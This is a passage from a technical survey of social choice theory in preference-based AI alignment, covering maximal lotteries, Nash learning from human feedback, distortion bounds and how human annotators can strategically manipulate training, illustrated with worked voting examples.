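Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the lottery's probabilities for the other responses. If the 23 annotators also rank B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, directly below B, the lottery gives B′ a probability of 0 and the other probabilities stay the same. If B′ is just as good as B, the two share B's 7/11. Under the Borda count, adding the slightly worse paraphrase changed the winner.

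In 2016 Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies two consistency axioms. The first, a version of reinforcement, requires that if the rule gives two separate groups the same lottery, it also gives that lottery to the combined group. The second, a strong form of clone independence, also covers how clones divide their probability among themselves. No deterministic rule satisfies both axioms.

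The nine ballots used earlier show how a lottery avoids the conflict between reinforcement and Condorcet consistency. The first group elects A with certainty, while the second, a symmetric cycle, gives each response a probability of 1/3. Reinforcement applies only when both groups choose the same lottery, so it doesn't constrain the result for the combined group, and B can win there as the Condorcet winner.

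Maximal lotteries don't satisfy Arrow's IIA in its original sense. A beats B on the 23 ballots, so the lottery would always pick A if they were the only two responses. Adding C makes B more than twice as likely as A. Maximal lotteries do satisfy the weaker property that removing a response with probability 0 leaves the lottery maximal.

Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the result a great deal, however close the copies are, because the lottery depends on the ratios between margins, which can be large even when every margin is tiny. Suppose 101 annotators prefer A to B by 51 to 50, so the lottery always picks A. Then a paraphrase of A, called A′, is added. One annotator prefers A to B but B to A′, so B beats A′ by 51 to 50. The annotators prefer A′ to A by 52 to 49. The three responses now form a cycle with margins of 1, 1 and 3, and the lottery gives B a probability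 of 60 per cent, up from 0.

The lottery also isn't strategyproof. Suppose one of the four annotators who rank C, A, B on the 23 ballots pretends to prefer A to C. C's margin over A falls from 7 to 5, and the probabilities become 3/9 for A, 5/9 for B and 1/9 for C. C, the annotator's true favourite, is now more likely to be chosen, and B, their last choice, is less likely. Lowering C on a ballot has raised C's probability, so the lottery also fails a natural version of monotonicity.

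### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't write a linear program with a separate probability for every possible text. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to a language model's whole policy. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change.

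The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a person would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it judges each pair separately. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the average probability that a response from $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$. The goal is

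$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This probability is one half plus half the expected majority margin, with margins measured as shares of the population. The solution for a single prompt and a finite list of responses is therefore a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the equivalence for all texts up to a maximum length, counting an indifferent annotator as half a vote for each side.

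The simplest form of training would find the best reply to the current policy, make that the new policy and repeat. On the 23 ballots this never settles. The best reply to a model that always gives A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Nash learning takes smaller steps and adds a KL penalty to keep both players close to the reference model:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

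The number $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty, as $\beta$ does in RLHF. The game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues approaches it by repeating two steps:

1. Form an opponent by moving the current policy $\pi_t$ slightly towards the reference model: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Raise the probability of responses that do well against this opponent: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\,\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

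The policy ends up close to the equilibrium only if the step size $\eta$ is small. Developers can't carry out these steps exactly for every text with a large language model, so they approximate them with gradient updates on sampled responses.

On the 23 ballots, with a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the equilibrium depends on $\tau$ as follows:

| $\tau$ | A | B | C |
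|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% |
| 0.01 | 20.8% | 65.3% | 13.9% |
| Close to 0 | 27.3% | 63.6% | 9.1% |

With a weak penalty, ordinary RLHF gives C more than 99 per cent of the time, while Nash learning gives a mixture in which B is most common.

Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a simpler variant in 2024. A single policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This reward is a Borda score. Ordinary reward training scores responses against a sample fixed in advance, but here the opponents come from the current policy, so as C becomes more common, responses face it more often, and B's reward rises because B beats C. At equilibrium, every response the policy still gives wins half of its comparisons on average.

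### What the experiments test

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summarisation. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports controlled experiments on the cases where RLHF and maximal lotteries differ in theory. In these experiments, the paper's method followed the majority's preference, handled cyclic preferences in a principled way and was more robust than RLHF to irrelevant alternatives.

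Experiments of this kind can show that self-play training reaches roughly the outcome the theorems predict. They don't show whether people would be more satisfied with the resulting chatbot, which depends partly on how often real majorities cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that if the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning and RLHF choose the same response once the KL penalty is negligible. But the two methods can differ even when majorities don't cycle, because Borda can reject a Condorcet winner, and this may be the stronger practical argument for Nash learning.

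### Cost and the preference model

Comparing responses in pairs takes more work than scoring them one at a time. Nine responses require nine scores from a reward model but 36 judgments from a preference model, or 72 if the developer presents each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. DPO can learn from a stored set of comparisons, whereas self-play needs new responses and new judgments as the policy changes.

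The result also depends on how accurately the preference model estimates close votes. On the 23 ballots, A beats B by 12 to 11. If the model estimated 11 to 12, B would beat both others, and B's probability would rise from 64 to 100 per cent. Borda scores would barely change, although a small difference in them can also have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

A preference model can also predict a cycle where human majorities have none. Developers often use language models as judges, and the models that Chawla and colleagues studied were inconsistent even about city populations. A lottery trained on such judgments might mix several responses when the human majority clearly preferred one. A developer could check for this by having a panel judge every pair in some of the predicted cycles.

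### Is it acceptable to answer at random?

Mixed answers, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, do so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the first example about a joke, 60 annotators prefer the joke and 40 prefer a refusal. Under the maximal lottery, the model always tells the joke. Under Nash learning with a KL penalty and a neutral reference model, it tells the joke 73 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 0.01. A large minority gets almost nothing, while in a cycle a response with little support may still appear regularly.

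The lottery is easier to defend for the three groups whose preferences over the sharp joke, the mild joke and the refusal form a cycle. It gives each response a probability of 1/3, so each group gets its favourite a third of the time and none of the three majorities is permanently overruled. This is fair before the draw, but whichever response the model gives, two thirds of the annotators would prefer a particular other one.

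Random answers are good enough for some requests but not others. Varied answers to a request for a joke do little harm, and many users would welcome them. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine needs the same correct answer every time, even if annotators disagree. Random answers also make a model harder to audit, because an auditor can't tell from one conversation how it usually behaves.

A developer can use the lottery without showing users the randomness. The developer could draw a response once and train the model to give it consistently, which keeps the draw fair but leaves some people with the same unwelcome answer every time. The developer could also treat a mixed lottery as a sign that the list lacks a response most people can accept, and look for a new one. For the joke, the model could ask what kind of humour the user has in mind. If majorities prefer this question to each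 of the three original responses, it is a Condorcet winner, and the model no longer needs to choose at random.

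## How much satisfaction is lost by learning from comparisons alone?

Maximal lotteries, the Borda count and ordinary reward training all depend on how many people prefer one response to another, but not on how strongly they prefer it. We can judge these methods by axioms or by average utility, which measures how good the model's responses are, on average, for the people who get them.

### The case for average utility

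The economist John Harsanyi argued for this standard in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries over outcomes as expected utility theory requires, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to widely accepted axioms to justify adding up utilities in alignment, but notes that its utilities concern definite outcomes, while the utilitarian theorem concerns lotteries.

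Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight still requires assuming that a unit of utility means the same for each person.

### Two populations with the same data

Even if the goal is to maximise average utility, it may be impossible to tell from comparisons alone which response does so. The earlier example from Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this for people who always choose the response they prefer. Real choices are less consistent, which helps because people change their answers more often when their preference is slight than when it is strong.

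Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a personal Bradley–Terry model. A user's utility $u(y)$ for each response lies between 0 and 1, and the user chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The RLHF formula uses the same letter for the weight on the KL penalty, which is a separate quantity. With $\beta = 5$, a user picks the better of two responses 62 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.1, and 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 1.

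Now consider two populations of 100 users, each of whom compares A and B once:

| Population | Users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.1 | 0 |

In population 1, the 20 users nearly always choose A, and the other 80 choose B 62 per cent of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. (The split is exact if the smaller utility is 0.1007.) Population 2 swaps A and B, so A wins half there too. But A's average utility is 0.2 in population 1 and 0.08 in population 2, while B's is 0.08 in population 1 and 0.2 in population 2. The developer couldn't learn which response is better by collecting comparisons from more users in the same population.

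Satisfaction is lost because choice probabilities flatten out as preferences get stronger. A utility gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the win rate only four times as far from 50 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that populations like these exist whenever the probability isn't a linear function of the gap. In 2011, Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia studied a simpler case in which each person votes for a single alternative with probability equal to its utility. Counting votes then gives an unbiased estimate of total utility.

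### Measuring the loss

Since the best response can't always be found, the next best thing is a limit on how much worse a method's choice can be. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced such a measure, called distortion, in 2006. For a method $f$, it is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_y \mathrm{AvgUtil}(y)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(f)},$$

where $\mathrm{AvgUtil}(f)$ is the average utility of what the method selects. A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it delivers half of the achievable average.

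Early research assumed that voters' rankings match their utilities perfectly, and found that some voting rules can still choose very poor outcomes. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B wins the Borda count and beats each rival by two groups to one. But if everyone values their favourite at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0, B's average utility is nearly 0, while each of the others averages about a third. B's average can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the Borda count and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion.

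Plurality has close to the lowest distortion possible for a rule that doesn't use chance, yet its distortion still grows with the square of the number of alternatives. Gölz and colleagues regard plurality's near-optimal result as a weakness of the framework, since few voting theorists favour the rule. Many researchers have turned to models in which utilities behave like distances, where several natural rules have a fixed upper limit on distortion. These models make the strong assumption that if one user likes both X and Y, anyone else who likes X must like Y as well.

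### A limit that applies to every method

Inconsistent choices make the picture much better, because they reveal something about strength of preference. But Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The limit is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.00 for $\beta = 10$. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

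The proof uses a larger version of population 1. Suppose there are a thousand responses, one of which is worth 1 to a fifth of the users and nothing to the rest, who value each of the other responses at 0.1. Comparisons between any two responses split evenly, so a method can only find the special response by luck. The method will almost always deliver an average of 0.08 when 0.2 was possible. Making the minority smaller and the majority's preference weaker raises the ratio of the possible average to the delivered one towards $D(\beta)$.

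The formula compares how weak and strong preferences affect the data. When utility gaps are small, the win rate rises by $\beta/4$ per unit of utility. At that rate, a gap of 1 would raise it by 1.25 when $\beta = 5$. The actual rise is 0.493, because a probability can't exceed 1. The strong preference therefore counts for 2.53 times less than it should.

If each user makes several comparisons, patterns in individual users' answers might reveal the special response. However, a small change to the utilities makes this response lose narrowly to every other one, making it a Condorcet loser. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of responses. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. To do better, a developer would need a method that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability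 above $1/m$, which most voting theorists would find hard to accept.

### Why some training methods lose more

The methods differ a good deal in how close they come to this limit:

| Method | Distortion | With $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | $D(\beta)$, or about $\beta/2$ | 2.5 |
| Borda, and RLHF without a KL constraint | From about $\beta$ (when $\beta$ is large) to $D(\beta)^2$ | Between 3.5 and 6.4 |
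| RLHF and DPO with a KL constraint | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | 10 or more |
| RLHF when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently | No upper limit | No upper limit |

**Nash learning** gets the best possible guarantee because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate of $x$ over $y$ exceeds one half by no more than

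$$\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x) - \ell\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y)\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

Let $x$ be the Nash policy and $y$ the best policy. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time, this expression can't be negative, so the ratio of the two averages is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\beta)$. The argument also works under a KL constraint, as long as both policies must obey it.

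**Borda** can lose more because it scores each response by how it does against the opponents it is compared with, so two errors can multiply. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and B is the opponent in nearly every comparison. C can narrowly beat B even though B's average utility is 2.5 times as high, and A can only tie with B even though A's average is 1.37 times B's. C then wins the Borda count with less than a third of A's average utility. A would beat C in a direct vote, but the developer hardly ever compares them.

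**RLHF with a KL constraint** has a further problem. The constraint may rule out the response that the reward model scores highest, leaving a choice between responses whose relative scores are unreliable. The following example is a simplified version of one by Gölz and colleagues, again with $\beta = 5$:

| Response | Utility for 99% of users | Utility for 1% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
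|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.099 | 1.59% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.66% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.990 | – |

Suppose C makes up 99.8 per cent of the sampled responses and A and B make up 0.1 per cent each. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on their results against C. The majority's preference for A over B barely affects those results, because the majority nearly always chooses C over either. B's devoted minority affects them more, so B gets a slightly higher reward, even though A would win 62 per cent of direct comparisons with B.

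This does no harm if the model can give C. But suppose the reference model gives A half the time, B half the time, and C almost never. A KL constraint can leave the policy free to move between A and B while keeping it away from C. RLHF then chooses B, and users get a tenth of the average utility they would have gotten from A. With a larger $\beta$, an even smaller minority is enough to put B ahead, which is why the loss can grow exponentially.

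Nash learning would choose A because it compares A and B directly, but it would need a lot of data, since only one comparison in 500,000 would be between the two.

The example also depends on a reference model that gives C an extremely low probability. The rewards of A and B differ by less than 0.05, while C's is about 4 higher. Unless the reference model's probability of C is far below $10^{-90}$, the limited change that RLHF can make will mainly be to make C more likely, which users would welcome. A whole kind of answer is rarely that improbable, though an individual long text easily can be.

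*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, supports this more favourable view of RLHF. It studies a version with clipped rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta$ times a bound on the log ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. In the example above, this log ratio is more than 200 for C. If the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of $\beta$, so it grows no faster than the best possible guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers therefore have good reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's responses, and to be careful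 with comparisons of other models' responses.

**Pairs that aren't drawn independently** can make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large. For example, in a chain of responses, people who like one response may like the next slightly less, while a small new group likes the next one very much. The new group can be just large enough for each comparison between neighbours to split evenly. Average utility still rises at every step, but the comparisons don't show this because they give too little weight to the new group's strong preference. If developers compare only neighbours, all the responses get the same reward, although the last one in a long chain may have hundreds of times the average utility of the first.

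Gölz and colleagues apply this warning to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits the same kind of scores as reward training and includes new and highly ranked models in comparisons more often than others.

### How large is the loss in practice?

Distortion describes the worst population that a theorist can construct, and real populations may be much kinder. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a better bound for groups whose members nearly agree on a favourite. Let $W^*$ be the highest average utility that one policy can give the whole group, and let $R$ be the extra average utility if each member could have their own favourite instead. With enough data, Nash learning on that group delivers at least

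$$W^* - \big(D(\beta)-1\big)R.$$

Suppose $\beta = 5$, $W^* = 0.80$, and giving each person their favourite would raise the average utility to 0.85. This bound guarantees an average of 0.72, whereas the worst-case bound guarantees only 0.32.

Brodkey and colleagues also tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the result on held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given it 28 per cent more utility. Their own method, which can treat groups differently, reduced this to 1.08. Both figures are far below the worst case for $\beta = 5$. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing between pieces of open-ended text, and the simulated comparisons don't test whether people choose as the model assumes.

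The theory also assumes that $\beta$ is the same for everyone. If some annotators are careless, their answers look like those of people with weak preferences, and the method will give their preferences too little weight. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and assume the policy can give any mixture of responses. A real reward model has to generalise across prompts, which can cause further losses, including reversals of unanimous preferences.

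For Nash learning with a KL penalty instead of a fixed constraint, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies at least as close to the reference model as it is. A penalty so high that the model hardly changes would satisfy this guarantee but achieve very little. An average also does not show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines which participants or groups generate it.

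### What richer feedback makes possible

Maximising average utility is only one reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but an egalitarian who cares most about the worst-off would choose the first. So would someone who maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Nash welfare also avoids part of the problem of comparing utilities between people, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every response and leaves their ranking unchanged. It still requires a meaningful zero point for each person.

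One comparison per person isn't enough for these goals, because votes can split evenly both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when half the people strongly prefer each one.

Two comparisons per person can separate these cases. Suppose each user picks between a joke and a plain answer for two different prompts. People with strong tastes will usually make the same kind of choice both times, while indifferent people will do so only about half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, led by Keertana Chidambaram and Luise Ge, on models in which a user's preferences are weighted sums of features. In these models, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is. A developer could then aim for average utility, Nash welfare or an egalitarian goal.

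Those conditions matter because two answers about the same pair wouldn't distinguish populations 1 and 2. Even if users answered independently each time, about 31 per cent of each population would choose A twice and about 31 per cent would choose B twice. Three independent answers would be enough, since 24 per cent of population 1 would choose A every time and 19 per cent would choose B every time, with the figures reversed in population 2. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so a developer would do better to ask about different pairs. The developer must also record which answers came from the same person.

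Choosing the best of three responses can reveal more than choosing between two. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and others that, under suitable conditions, these three-way choices identify almost everything about how utilities vary across a population. This would again make all three goals achievable.

Developers can record **response times** without asking annotators extra questions. People with a strong preference tend to decide quickly, so response times can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't show. This is most directly useful for estimating average utility. But long texts, difficult questions and interruptions also slow annotators down, and a developer would have to separate those delays from real indecision.

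## Can annotators game the result?

Every method described so far takes the annotators' answers at face value. But an annotator who cares how the model turns out can sometimes do better by misreporting. On the 23 ballots from the comparison of voting rules, two such voters are enough to change the winner under four common rules:

| Rule | Honest winner | True ranking of the two voters | What they report | Result |
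|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | C, A, B | A, C, B | A wins with 10 votes to 9 for B and 4 for C |
| Instant runoff | A | B, C, A | C, B, A | B drops out first, and C beats A by 15 to 8 |
| Borda | C | A, B, C | B, A, C | B wins with 26 points to 25 for C and 18 for A |
| Ranked pairs | B | C, B, A | C, A, B | C wins |

Under plurality, instant runoff and Borda, each pair of voters gets its second choice instead of its last. Under ranked pairs, the two voters get their first choice instead of their second by raising A's margin over B from 1 to 5. B's three-vote win over C is then the narrowest majority in the cycle, so the rule overrides it.

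All of these voters truthfully report the order of the old winner and the new one. The two Borda voters prefer B to C, and their false ballots still rank B above C. They help B against C by moving A. A rule that satisfied IIA would prevent this, so giving up IIA creates opportunities for manipulation.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that if a rule picks a single winner for every possible set of rankings, and at least three alternatives can win, it can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Strategyproof means that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, and a dictatorship always elects one particular voter's favourite. Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two alternatives, and so is choosing the median favourite when preferences are single-peaked.

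The theorem implies only that some voter can gain on some set of ballots. On these 23 ballots, a single voter doing the same would only force a tie under plurality, Borda and ranked pairs, and would change nothing under instant runoff.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the voter's ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or can only choose between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must elect any alternative that everyone ranks first, the only strategyproof option is random dictatorship, which draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and elects that voter's favourite.

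Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and selects its first choice, so annotators can't gain by lying. If every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, each response's chance of winning equals the share of annotators who rank it first, which is the target that Xiao and colleagues suggested for training. But a compromise that nobody ranks first can never win. If 100 annotators have 100 different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much, the model never gives that response.

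### Does difficulty protect a rule?

A rule could be manipulable in theory but safe in practice if voters can't work out how to manipulate it. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began a line of research on rules under which finding a successful misreport is computationally hard. Nanson's rule, for example, repeatedly eliminates the alternatives with below-average Borda scores. Finding a ballot that makes a chosen alternative win under this rule is NP-hard when the number of alternatives is unbounded.

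The NP-hardness of manipulation offers little protection, because it concerns the worst case on long lists. A voter who knows the other ballots can try every ranking of a short list. Even on long lists, manipulation may be easy in most cases, although it is hard in some.

Manipulating an election is harder for a voter who doesn't know the other ballots. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to act as a single strategic voter in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's utilities and partial information about the ballots, such as the first-place totals, the majority margins or only the winners under honest voting. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers compared eight rules and 26 sizes of network, and measured how hard each rule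 is to manipulate by the size of network needed to do so profitably.

Borda was highly manipulable even when voters had limited information. Instant runoff was not, although a voter who knew every ballot could have gained quite a lot by manipulating it. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall.

This result is a problem for ordinary reward training, which tends towards Borda. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore includes Condorcet-consistent rules among the possible defences. These rules make manipulation harder but don't rule it out, as the ranked pairs example shows.

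The experiments tested one strategic voter at a time, not organised groups. But small elections are a fair comparison for annotation, because only a few people judge any given pair of responses. One label is therefore more likely to change the result than one ballot among thousands, which almost never does. Annotators who can't see each other's labels have to guess them to vote strategically, but under Borda a rough guess may be enough.

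### One strategic annotator

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that strategic annotators can manipulate two existing training methods designed for people who disagree. The paper uses the linear model of features and weights, and the developer estimates each annotator's weights from that person's labels. One method then maximises the annotators' average reward, while the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

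Suppose one annotator values only humour and another only detail. Response X scores 0.5 on both features, while Y scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for detail. With honest labels, X has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the reported totals become 0.5 for X and 0.75 for Y, so the model gives Y. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, because X then appears to give the first annotator zero reward.

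In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can destroy nearly all the value of the trained model. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, all the annotators but one want response X. The last one claims an intense preference for a feature that nobody cares about and that only response Y has. The method then chooses Y, which is worthless to the others and worth very little even to the annotator who lied.

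The example works because the honest annotators' preferences are weak. Of the 40 annotators, the 39 honest ones each have 1/39 of the maximum weight the method allows, while the strategist claims the maximum. A developer could reduce the damage by lowering the maximum, but that would also give less weight to genuinely strong preferences.

Complete strategyproofness also limits the utility a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method gives at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility in the worst case, however many labels it has. For 40 annotators, that is 2.5 per cent. Their proof turns an election into a training problem by giving each response its own feature. Each annotator gets a utility of 1 from their favourite response, slightly less from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. By Gibbard's results,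 the only strategyproof methods are then dictatorships, choices between two fixed responses, and lotteries over these. If the annotators have different favourites but the same second choice, a dictator's favourite satisfies one person, while the shared second choice would satisfy nearly everyone.

### Taking the median, or paying for honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature of its responses independently. The best policy then makes each feature as high as possible if its combined weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so each feature is in effect decided by a separate yes-or-no vote.

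Their method takes the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. An annotator who likes humour but finds that the median weight is negative can't make it positive by claiming to like humour more. In practice the developer has only estimates of the weights, so the method assumes the least favourable values within their margins of error. These errors leave some room for gain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an annotator's possible gain is at most

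$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of labels per annotator, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly those labels cover the policies that training could produce. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many labels.

The loss in average utility, compared with the best policy, is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy alone. The second term grows with the number of annotators. To keep it constant when their number doubles, each annotator must supply about four times as many labels, which makes eight times as many in total.

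The first term is meant to shrink as annotators join, because the median of their weights should approach the average. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the earlier example, where 60 people gain one unit from a joke and 40 lose three, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, so a model trained this way tells the joke however many annotators join in the same proportions. The assumption that features are independent is also strong. In the earlier lock-picking example, the more helpful responses were also more harmful, and a developer couldn't have set the two features separately.

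Another approach uses payments. Mechanisms of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type charge each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the example with humour and detail, the lie would gain the first annotator 0.25 and cost them 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to peer-prediction schemes, which use payments to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The payment has to exceed whatever the annotator gains by changing the model, which may be a lot for someone with a political aim.

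### Voting query by query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, takes a different route. In their setting, a model faces many queries and chooses between two options each time. Write $\alpha_z$ for the difference between the features of the two options in query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ chooses the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$, and its impact is

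$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\big].$$

The impact $\psi(\theta)$ is the average amount of each feature that the model's choices deliver, compared with choosing by coin toss. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gets an average utility of $\theta_n^\top\psi(\theta)$ relative to the coin toss, so the impact is enough to work out how the model affects each person.

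For example, suppose half the queries offer a choice between a funny and a serious answer, and half between a detailed and a brief one. Ann's weights are 4 for humour and 1 for detail, and Ben's are −1 for humour and 1 for detail. The possible impacts form a square with corners at (±1/4, ±1/4).

| Method | Answers | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility, honest reports | Always funny, always detailed | 1.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
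| The same, but Ben claims −9 for humour | Always serious, always detailed | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Random dictatorship | Funny half the time, always detailed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The set of possible impacts is always convex, with flat sides, and symmetrical around zero. Finding the model with the highest average utility is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even though utility depends on the model's weights in a complicated way.

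Wojtowicz and colleagues use an older idea from economics to describe every strategyproof method. Given everyone else's reports, a person faces a menu of impacts that their own report can't enlarge, and the method must give them their favourite item on it. Maximising average utility fails this test because an honest report gets Ben funny answers when his menu also includes the serious ones he prefers. The description doesn't specify the menus, and finding a complete list of strategyproof methods is an open problem even for simple lotteries over a fixed list of alternatives.

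In a smaller family of methods, people vote on each query separately. These methods consider only which option each person prefers, and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen. Majority voting on every query and random dictatorship both belong to this family. All such methods are strategyproof, because a person's total utility is a sum over queries and a false vote on one query can't help on another. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out majority voting here because the theorem assumes people can have any preference over the outcomes, while these preferences are linear in the features.

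One way to run a random dictatorship is to keep a separate model for each person and draw one for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can give everyone the same average utility as this lottery, provided the target impact lies inside the set of possible impacts. If it lies on the edge, a single model can get arbitrarily close. Ann and Ben's lottery is on the edge because they agree about detail, and a model with a weight of 0 for humour and a very large weight for detail comes close to it. The single model matches the lottery's average effects, but may not give the same answer to each query.

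### Is ordinary training strategyproof after all?

Under the same assumptions, reward training is close to a random dictatorship, a procedure that answers each query by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. If the training queries resemble those the model will later face, the trained model gives everyone the same average utility as this procedure. The procedure is strategyproof when annotators always choose the option they prefer.

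An annotator whose choices vary can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers serious answers might choose them 62 per cent of the time. If they choose them every time instead, they appear to have a very strong preference and have more influence on the model. Many people wouldn't regard this as lying, but it removes the information that inconsistent choices give about how strong a preference is.

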